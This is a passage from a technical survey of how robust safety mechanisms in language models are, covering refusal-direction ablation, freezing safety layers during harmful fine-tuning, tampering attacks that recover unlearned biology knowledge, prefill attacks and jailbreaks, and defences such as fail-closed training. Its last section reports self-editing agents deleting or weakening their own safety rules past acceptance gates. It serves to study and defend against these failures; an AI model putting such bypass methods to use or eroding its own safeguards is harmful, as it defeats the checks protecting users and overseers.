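Wu and colleagues take the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, the normal route in the toy network, which both sides accept as genuine, and apply the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. Part of this direction is disconnected, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject a genuine direction.

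This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the normal route passes. Wu and colleagues, however, state that rescaling would make the problem worse. The combined direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes at length 1, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same vector. The test cannot separate the two directions in the toy network at either length. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction look like the normal one. Evidence for an illusion has to come from real models, where heads and MLP layers are separate parts with different functions.

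Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2 small. Swapping the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own search reached 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They add that a reduction in logit difference can mislead, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's behaviour hardly changes. In their paper, Makelov and colleagues respond to the general worry about small effects by arguing that several components often share a task, so one that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. However, evidence that a search has restored refusal must include actual refusals.

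Wu and colleagues' last criticism concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalled, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only insert the desired answer, and that a search for a direction needs many training examples and separate test examples. The criticism is fair for the experiment on facts, but it does not apply to the one on names, which used separate test prompts.

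### Controls for a strong search

A tester can limit the search to activations that the model produces naturally. Mueller and colleagues recommend taking replacement values from real paired prompts to keep activations natural. In the toy network, every natural state has the form $(x, 0, x)$, so a check for that form would flag $(3, 2, 1)$. The experiments on ablation as a dose also became unreliable outside the natural range. Even Hadad and colleagues' certified test does not guarantee that the network's overall state is natural, because the circuit processes one input while the rest of the network carries values from another. Limiting the search is appropriate when an attacker can only write prompts. An attacker who can edit activations directly can go beyond that limit, so a claim of protection against them also needs the unrestricted search.

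Random controls show what a search can achieve without any relevant structure. If a search restores refusal, the tester could repeat it on a model with random weights in the searched layer, as well as on one without refusal training. Mueller and colleagues include random circuits in their benchmark. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, these scored 0.75, where 0 is a perfect match with the full model, while the best methods scored 0.02 to 0.03.

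The control also needs the same search budget, meaning the same number of prompts, optimisation steps and restarts. Mueller and colleagues compare circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, so that no method gains an advantage by keeping more of the model. They don't match the effort spent finding the circuits, and in a worst-case search that effort matters as much as size. In their comparison, Piras and colleagues gave the larger sets of refusal directions a much bigger search budget than the single direction.

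The private test set in the benchmark uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Testing on held-out prompts like these guards against overfitting, but it cannot detect a dormant route. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the direction still worked.

To rule out a dormant route, the tester has to trace how the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal which name to avoid write to this direction, which is also close to the one that most affects the name movers' attention (a cosine of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). A tester who has restored refusal can likewise check whether earlier parts of the model write to the direction and whether later parts respond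 to it. If no part writes to it when the model refuses an ordinary harmful request, the search probably supplied the signal.

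## Leaving the safety component alone and changing the rest of the weights

Testers search over weights by fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this, and some companies sell it as a service. To test the protection claim, the tester freezes the safety component so that training cannot change it, then trains the rest.

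### Freezing the safety-critical weights

An early test of this kind is in Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They first located the weights that matter for refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. Each weight $W_{ij}$ received the score

$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

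which estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight were zero. They computed this score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high on the first list but not on the second. In the 7B model, removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised attack success from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% in the intact model.

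They then fine-tuned the 7B model on small sets of ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. These are the attack success rates:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Even the smallest frozen set is about three times the size of the region whose removal had disabled refusal. Freezing two thirds of the model helped against fine-tuning on 10 examples but made little difference against 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

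The experiment refutes the claim that freezing the safety weights protects the safety behaviour. It does not establish that the model bypasses those weights, because training the other weights may have changed the input to the frozen ones, and so their output. Wei and colleagues also scored replies by phrase matching, so some of the replies they counted as successes may have been harmless.

### Freezing a band of layers

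Scattered weights may be the wrong thing to freeze. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for a continuous band of layers instead. They found where activations for harmful and harmless questions begin to diverge, then slightly scaled the weights of nearby bands up or down. They chose the band whose scaling most affected how often the model refused harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a computer process. In four chat models, this band covered five to nine layers near the middle.

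After fine-tuning on ordinary data, Llama-3-8B was willing to answer 44% of harmful requests, up from 6%. Freezing scattered weights chosen by Wei and colleagues' method left the figure at 44%, but freezing the band reduced it to 10%. The protection was weaker when the training data included harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that two of the models were willing to answer:

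| Harmful examples per 1,000 ordinary ones | Llama-2, nothing frozen | Llama-2, band frozen | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* also reports that a model can keep its safety while learning new tasks if certain safety-critical components stay frozen. Its project page, *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, gives their share as 7.5%.

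In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the published bands of layers against an attacker who trains only on harmful examples. Before this training, the four models refused more than 92% of harmful requests. After training on 100 examples with the band frozen, they refused between 0 and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results.

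The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, freezing worked reasonably well when the share of harmful training examples was low and poorly when it was high. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a larger block of layers frozen, Lee and colleagues found that refusal stayed at 74% to 92% when 5% of the examples were harmful, but fell to between 8% and 14% when 15% were. Li and colleagues' 50 and 200 harmful examples per 1,000 ordinary ones are shares of about 5% and 17%. Freezing may therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can choose to include a larger share.

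### The damage moves

Lee and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to isolating a bypass. They ran an unrestricted attack on six models, then ran each original model and its attacked version on the same text. At a single layer, they replaced the attacked model's entire residual stream with the original's for every token of the reply. Replacing it at an early layer had little effect, but from a certain depth onwards refusal returned abruptly. They then froze every layer up to that depth and ran the attack again on the layers above.

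After 100 harmful examples, none of the six models refused more than 4% of requests, compared with at least 91% before the attack. A classifier that judged whether the replies were unsafe gave a less uniform picture:

| Model | Layers frozen | Unsafe replies, nothing frozen | Unsafe replies, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% |
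| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% |

With the layers frozen, the classifier rated 30% of replies as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, up from 7%. Two thirds of those replies included a legal or ethical warning, much like the warnings Qwen3-4B gave after its refusal neurons were removed. Freezing therefore preserved some safe behaviour that a count of refusals misses, though most replies from most of the models were still unsafe.

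Since the frozen block starts at the first layer, a given prompt produces the same activations inside it as in the original model. The component therefore keeps both its weights and its output on that prompt, whereas the output of Wei and colleagues' frozen weights could change. The model stops refusing because the later layers now respond differently to that output.

In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the original activations at layer 15 after the unrestricted attack was enough to bring refusal back. The layers above could therefore still turn a normal signal into a refusal, even though the attack had changed them too. After the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, restoring the activations at layers 18, 21 or 24 achieved little, and refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28. The damage had moved to later layers, so the depth found in the first attack was not the only one where an attack could work.

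An attack can also succeed without changing the upper layers. When Lee and colleagues let the attack change only the first four layers, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and 50% to 95% of replies were unsafe. Any defence that freezes only a middle band of layers leaves those early layers open to attack. The two OLMo models were the most resistant, still refusing 33% to 96% of requests when the attack could change only the last one or two layers.

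Small attacks are easier to block. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing preserved refusal against attacks that used 10 harmful examples but failed against those that used 25. Lee and colleagues also tried to repair attacked models by subtracting the two strongest directions from each change to the weights. After short attacks, this restored refusal to 76–100% in four models, which suggests that much of the original mechanism was still there. But in Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker who knew about the repair and trained to evade it reduced post-repair refusal to zero.

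Some defences restrict the direction of each training update instead of freezing weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that these can fail even without an attacker. Updates may start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training loss gradually bends them towards those directions. If this acts like a constant acceleration $k$, the weights move a distance $d = \tfrac{1}{2}kt^2$ along a sensitive direction in time $t$. If the loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, as $\tfrac{1}{2}sd^2$, it equals

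$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s\left(\tfrac{1}{2}kt^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\,s\,k^2t^4$$

This simplified calculation reproduces the paper's main result, that the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16, so a defence that looks sound in a short test may fail in a longer one. Completely freezing a weight prevents it from drifting, so this argument does not explain the cases where freezing fails.

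The important components may also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compared methods for finding components before fine-tuning, and found that gradient-based methods best predicted which components would matter afterwards.

### Did the behaviour survive, or did the model learn it again?

Sometimes the removal is itself the safety measure, as in unlearning, where a developer tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. Unlearning depends on that knowledge actually being gone. If the knowledge returns after further training, either the unlearning left part of it in place or the training taught it again. Only the first disproves the claim that the knowledge was gone, although both matter to a developer who releases the weights.

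A fast recovery suggests that something survived, but "fast" needs a standard of comparison. The best one is a similar model that never had the ability. If the treated model needs $T_{\text{removed}}$ training steps to reach a given score and the comparison model needs $T_{\text{never}}$, the share of training saved is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{removed}}}{T_{\text{never}}}$$

A value near 1 means most of the ability survived, and a value near 0 means the treated model had to learn it almost from scratch. Both models need the same training data and similar general ability, because a damaged model may learn everything more slowly.

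If an ability returns after training on text that does not demonstrate it, the model must already have had most of what it needed. Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning examples were ordinary instructions, so they could not have taught the model how to commit crimes. The "new pathway" may therefore be the general ability to follow instructions, which the model had before its safety training.

Lee and colleagues' results show why the comparison model matters. After the attack, a probe trained on the original model could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. This is weak evidence that the refusal mechanism survived, because the ability to tell the prompts apart mostly comes from earlier training. Models without any safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions (AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976).

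### Concepts that return after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied three small models trained to label names in text. They ranked neurons by the strength of their response to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task. In DistilBERT, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

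This recovery is weak evidence that the concept survived, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and the original training on the task had taken only three passes. Lo and colleagues did not train a comparison model that had never learned the task. In DistilGPT2, removing the selected neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so the selected neurons were not especially important in that model.

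The study is more informative about where a concept reappears. In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to place names had been most common in layer 6, the last layer, but after retraining they were most common in layer 4. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 these neurons became more evenly spread over the layers. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One in DistilBERT had responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and later also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues caution that a neuron's old and new roles are only loosely linked. Still, a developer who monitored only the pruned neurons would miss the concept's return.

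### Does better localisation prevent relearning?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, designed a test that more clearly separates surviving knowledge from new learning. They trained three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained each model on the correct answers for half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport does not reveal another's, so correct answers about the second half must come mostly from surviving knowledge or guessing.

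The result depended on which parts of the model Guo and colleagues had edited. Most localisation methods look for components whose removal or replacement changes the answer, and these tend to be late components that put a retrieved fact into words. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. They found these layers by training probes to see where the athlete's sport first became readable. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts in the test half after edits to components chosen by their effect on the answer, but only about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. Random guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so 20% is little evidence that the knowledge survived.

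Probe results were consistent with this. In models edited by the first method, early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly, while models with edited retrieval layers represented it least. The relearning test, however, was informative for only one task. When the edit had changed the answer for every basketball player, retraining on half of the players naturally taught the model to answer "basketball" for the rest. On a set of general facts, no edited model relearned the answers, whichever parts had been edited.

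### Tampering as an evaluation

Unlearning methods for dangerous knowledge have done poorly on this kind of test. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B, producing 65 models at different stages of unlearning. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five that changed the prompt and six that tampered with the activations or weights. Each attack had to work across all questions, so it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer.

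The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. The best model from each method scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest prompt attack raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. For seven of the eight methods, the strongest tampering attack raised them to between 57% and 71%. A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

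The exception, a method called TAR, reached only 36%, but its models were poor at writing fluent text. They scored 0.12 on a test of longer answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so general damage to the models may explain TAR's apparent resistance.

The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step is unlikely to teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived. However, some of the attacks trained on biology papers, and Che and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned biology. They also fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. The success of this attack varied between models in much the same way as that of simpler prompt attacks, which suggests that both exploit similar weaknesses.

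Tampering is also useful for evaluating a model whose weights will stay private. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve, at least for models derived from Llama-3-8B.

### Putting knowledge where a developer can remove it

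A developer can decide before training where a model will store dangerous knowledge, instead of searching for it in the finished model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved parts. The researchers switched off the reserved parts on some of the other articles, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. At the end of training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

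They also trained models on filtered data, which provide the comparison missing from most unlearning studies. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then trained each model on biology until it did as well as a model trained on everything. The last column uses the strictly filtered model as the one that never had the ability:

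| Model | Steps needed | Biology text needed | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million tokens | 86% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens | 0% |
| Reserved parts removed | 350 | 92 million tokens | 0% |

By this measure, RMU left most of the knowledge in place, while removing the reserved parts left almost none. The strict filter is an imperfect baseline because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The model without the reserved parts was slightly worse at general text, which may have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of similar general ability, its advantage over the weak filter disappeared late in the retraining.

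The method also works despite some labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues separately trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, so this text could update the whole model. After the removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The labelled text had already concentrated Spanish in the reserved parts of the model, so the unlabelled text mostly updated those parts too.

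The evidence comes from models far smaller than current ones, and the tests measured how well they predict text rather than whether they can help with anything dangerous. The method also used about 5% more compute for the same general performance, and it offers no protection if a user supplies the missing information in the prompt. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested a similar approach on memorised text and got worse results. Its models performed worse than a standard model even before the reserved neurons were removed, and removing them caused further damage. That version kept ordinary and repeated text in entirely separate neurons, whereas Shilov and colleagues let most of their non-biology text update the whole model.

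*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to models that have already learned the dangerous material. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Further training on hazardous text updates only the router and a set of removable experts. The method blocks those experts during training on general text, which is meant to make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade from disuse.

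## Models trained to keep refusing after a part is removed

Training can spread a behaviour over several parts of a model so that the behaviour survives the loss of any one of them. Models trained this way are a useful check on ablation tests because their developers have tried to build in a backup, whereas in an ordinary model nobody knows in advance whether one exists.

### Training with one direction removed

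Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced a method called ReFAT. They fine-tuned three chat models to refuse harmful requests while they removed the refusal direction from the stream on a random share of the training passes. The models also practised answering harmless requests with the stream left alone. Because training changes the model, the researchers recomputed the direction every four steps. These are the attack success rates when they removed the direction from the finished models:

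| Model | Original | Same data, no removal in training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column shows that extra refusal training explains only part of the gain. The evidence that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation is weaker, because Yu and colleagues compared that direction only with random vectors, 99 per prompt.

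*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, the method removes that direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. It also trains the model to return to a refusal after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply. In Llama-3-8B, the success rate of attacks that remove the direction fell from 92.5% to 0.2% after this training.

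Llama-2-7B did less well. Removing the direction used in training gave an attack success rate of 0%, but removing a direction recomputed from the trained model gave 36.9%. The gap was wider in a version of Llama-3-8B trained with fewer removals, at 11.1% for the old direction and 73.5% for the new one. Training seems to have moved that model's refusals to a different direction instead of giving them a backup, which a tester who reused the old direction would have missed.

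It is unclear whether recomputing the direction during training helps. When Xie and colleagues tried it in Llama-3-8B, attack success after removal was still 75.8%, and they found the recomputed directions unstable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT on eight models and also got poor results. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a direction estimated from the defended model gave a harm score of 0.734 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.801 without the defence. They argue that training against one estimated direction still lets an attacker estimate another. However, ReFAT has no official code, so differences in implementation may explain some of the failure. The comparison also comes from researchers proposing a rival defence.

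### Removing all the earlier directions as well

Coalson and Hong argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that ordinary refusal training is fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. Removing one of a model's several refusal directions is often enough to stop refusals. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal, can exploit the same weakness, and six kinds reduced activity along the refusal direction by up to 83%. The argument fits some models less well, since Llama-2 70B with its system prompt still refused most requests after the removal.

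A fail-closed model would go on refusing when one mechanism fails. In terms of the earlier toy models with two directions, the aim is to turn "both needed" into "either enough". The training procedure has three steps:

1. Search by gradient for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to a list, and build a projection that removes every direction on the list.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with that projection applied at every layer and token. On 4,700 harmless prompts, train it without the projection to behave like the original model.

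Coalson and Hong repeat these steps ten times. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the projection is

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

The perpendicular vectors are needed because the directions themselves may not be perpendicular to each other, in which case removing one can reintroduce a component along another. Suppose the stream is $h = (2, 3, 5)$ and the directions are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing the first gives $(0, 3, 5)$. Removing the second from that gives $(-1.5, 1.5, 5)$, which again has a component along the first. Projecting out both together gives $(0, 0, 5)$.

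### What survives when all ten are gone

For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama-3-8B, removing only the newest direction in each round. They then tested each finished model with one direction removed, then two, and so on up to all ten. Attack success rose from 0% to 97% in the comparison model, but only from 0% to 1% in the fail-closed one.

The 1% result shows that something outside the ten directions can produce refusals, but not that the ten are backups for one another. The tenth round of training uses this same removal, whereas the comparison model never had to refuse with more than one direction missing. Jailbreaks are a more independent test because neither model trained on them. In Gemma-2-2B, four jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often when training had removed only one direction at a time, so removing directions together during training seems to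 add robustness.

Ordinary ablation would miss this redundancy, because removing the first direction from the fail-closed model changes almost nothing. Adding directions one at a time to harmless requests was more informative. With five of the ten directions, the model answered fewer than 80% of the requests, and with three of those five it answered fewer than 10%. This is the pattern expected from Chen and colleagues' OR gate.

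Coalson and Hong also measured how active each direction was without adding or removing any. The first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. Jailbreaks reduced activity along all five. Two of the attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, reduced it by 53% to 58% along the first two directions and by 25% to 45% along the next three.

The last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot capture. The rule for accepting new directions may also explain this. A candidate of length 1 counted as new if more than 0.00001 of its length lay outside the span of the earlier directions, and the activity measurements used only that part. A late direction could therefore be almost entirely a mixture of earlier ones, so ten rounds of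 training do not necessarily produce ten backups.

### Searching the finished model again

Coalson and Hong also searched each finished model for a new direction. The table gives attack success rates after removing one direction optimised by gradient. CAT is a defence that trains a model to withstand small changes to its input vectors:

| Model | Original | Fail-closed | DeepRefusal | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
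| Llama-2-7B | 63.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.0% | 17.0% | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 93.0% | 1.5% | 22.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 25.0% |

In the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, removing one new direction weakened refusal more than removing all ten old ones together. Removing the usual difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 0% in that model, so that test would not have revealed the weakness. Coalson and Hong removed only one new direction at a time, and removing several together might weaken refusal further, as it did in Qwen3-8B.

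CAT never removes a direction during training, yet it did about as well as fail-closed training in three of the four models. If a model keeps refusing after a direction is removed, that is therefore weak evidence that it was deliberately trained to have separate pathways. The Llama-3-8B model trained with CAT also answered only 18% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some of its resistance may be a general tendency to refuse.

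The neuron removals mentioned earlier are also ambiguous evidence. Coalson and Hong removed neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones, using many cut-offs. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% in general accuracy. The fail-closed models typically lost about 19% before reaching that rate. Coalson and Hong take this as a sign of redundancy among neurons, but refusal may instead have come to share neurons with other abilities, so that removing those neurons damages both. Coalson and Hong also scored these replies by their opening words, which is unreliable for a damaged model.

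The protection claim fails more clearly. If an attacker writes the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply, the fail-closed Llama-3-8B continues with harmful content 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, even with all its directions intact. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against the fail-closed versions of Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5-14B. DeepRefusal, which trains the model on such openings, kept the success rate to 0.4% in Xie and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B.

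### The cost in mistaken refusals

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded on average 1.6% of the time against fail-closed training, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 4.5% for CAT. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist changes to its activations meant to provoke harmful replies, came closest at 2.1%, and its difference from fail-closed training was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). On Gemma-2-9B, an attack that reverses the order of words succeeded 21.5% of the time against fail-closed training and never against latent adversarial training.

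Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage over latent adversarial training in avoiding mistaken refusals. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original models answered 92% on average, the fail-closed models 80% and the models with latent adversarial training 61%. The effect of fail-closed training varied widely between models, with the share answered falling from 72% to 46% in Llama-2-7B but rising slightly in Qwen2.5-14B. The test used only 50 such prompts, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

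A model that refuses too much also looks safer in a removal test. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B, raising the removal probability from 0.5 to 1 increased mistaken refusals from 28.5% to 49.5%. Attack success after removal had already fallen to 3.3% at 0.5.

### Defences that mislead the tester

A removal can also fail because the tester removed the wrong thing. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that leaves the refusal mechanism unchanged and adds a strong decoy signal. The difference in means then points towards the decoy, so an attacker removes the decoy and the model keeps refusing, even though it may have only one refusal mechanism.

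Brugere and colleagues instead train a model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the estimated direction. They measure how well the two groups separate with

$$d = \frac{(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's activity along the direction. Training lowers $d$ while preserving refusals and ordinary answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after removal was 0.052, compared with 0.801 in the undefended model. Refusal must then rely on something that the difference in means does not capture, but that could still be a single mechanism. A gradient search on the defended model would be the natural next test. Brugere and colleagues did not run one.

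### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to make refusal redundant across attention heads. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they first ranked the heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction. Masking the top heads made four chat models considerably more harmful. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a request about poisoning food with 50 of its 1,024 heads masked. Srivastava and Panda had zeroed 20 heads in the same model with almost no effect, but they chose the heads by their attention to the system prompt.

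The remedy is to apply dropout to whole attention heads. While the model is being trained to refuse harmful requests, each head has a 50% chance of being switched off, and the outputs of the remaining heads are scaled up to compensate. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had guessed that dropout created the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and here the researchers used it to create backups deliberately.

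After this training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as Huang and colleagues masked more heads. One adaptive jailbreak's success rate fell from 100% in all four original models to between 0% and 4%. Another jailbreak still succeeded 21% of the time in Qwen2-7B. Mistaken refusals changed by less than 2.5 points in every model.

The results are consistent with dropout spreading refusal over more heads, but the removal test ranked heads by the same method before and after training. If some refusal now depends on heads that write along a different direction, the ranking would miss them, and the model would look more robust than it is. The jailbreak tests also compared the trained models with the original models, not with models trained on the same examples without dropout, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

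### How redundancy hides the loss of safeguards

Redundancy can also disappear unnoticed. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own instructions. The model's weights stay fixed, and the safeguards are written rules in its prompts. An acceptance gate keeps or rejects each edit by comparing the edited version with the previous one on a batch of tasks.

In one environment, the agent's notes sometimes contain another user's password. Four rules discourage the agent from using it, and either of two is enough on its own. One labels every note with its owner, and the other requires the agent to check a password against the user's own. The researchers measured misuse under all 16 combinations of rules and called a combination protected if misuse was at most 5%. A protected combination's margin is the smallest number of rules that must be deleted to end the protection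 (the size of its smallest blocking set). The full set of rules has a margin of 2.

Deleting a rule while another still worked caused new misuse in only 1.6% of runs. A typical batch had 40 tasks, about four of them with a trap, so the chance of seeing any new misuse was

$$1 - (1 - 0.016)^4 \approx 6\%$$

The researchers proposed one deletion at a time and ran six sequences of edits with each gate. They later gave the resulting instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B:

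| Gate accepts an edit if | Sequences that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks succeed | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| More tasks succeed, and 120 test runs show no new misuse | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks succeed, and the rules still protect after any single deletion | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| The gain in success is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

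With the first gate, four of the six sequences ended with no safeguards. The second gate kept the original model safe but let most of the redundancy disappear. The weaker model relied mainly on the ownership labels, so rules that were interchangeable for the original model were not for the weaker one.

The significance test did best here because deleting a rule brought almost no real benefit. In a second environment, where agents had only three steps to clear old files and the safety checks used up some of them, deletions brought large gains. The significance test then accepted many of them, and 7 of 12 sequences lost protection with the same model. The gate that tests every single deletion kept all its sequences protected, but it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 35 percentage points. Freezing the one essential rule lowered it by only 5 points, but the developer has to know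 which rule that is.

Most of these experiments used planted deletions, so they show how gates respond to an edit, not how often agents would propose one. When So and colleagues let an agent rewrite the rules freely, the gate that tests single deletions still let it weaken the password check in all three sequences. Every rule was still present, but one no longer served its original purpose.
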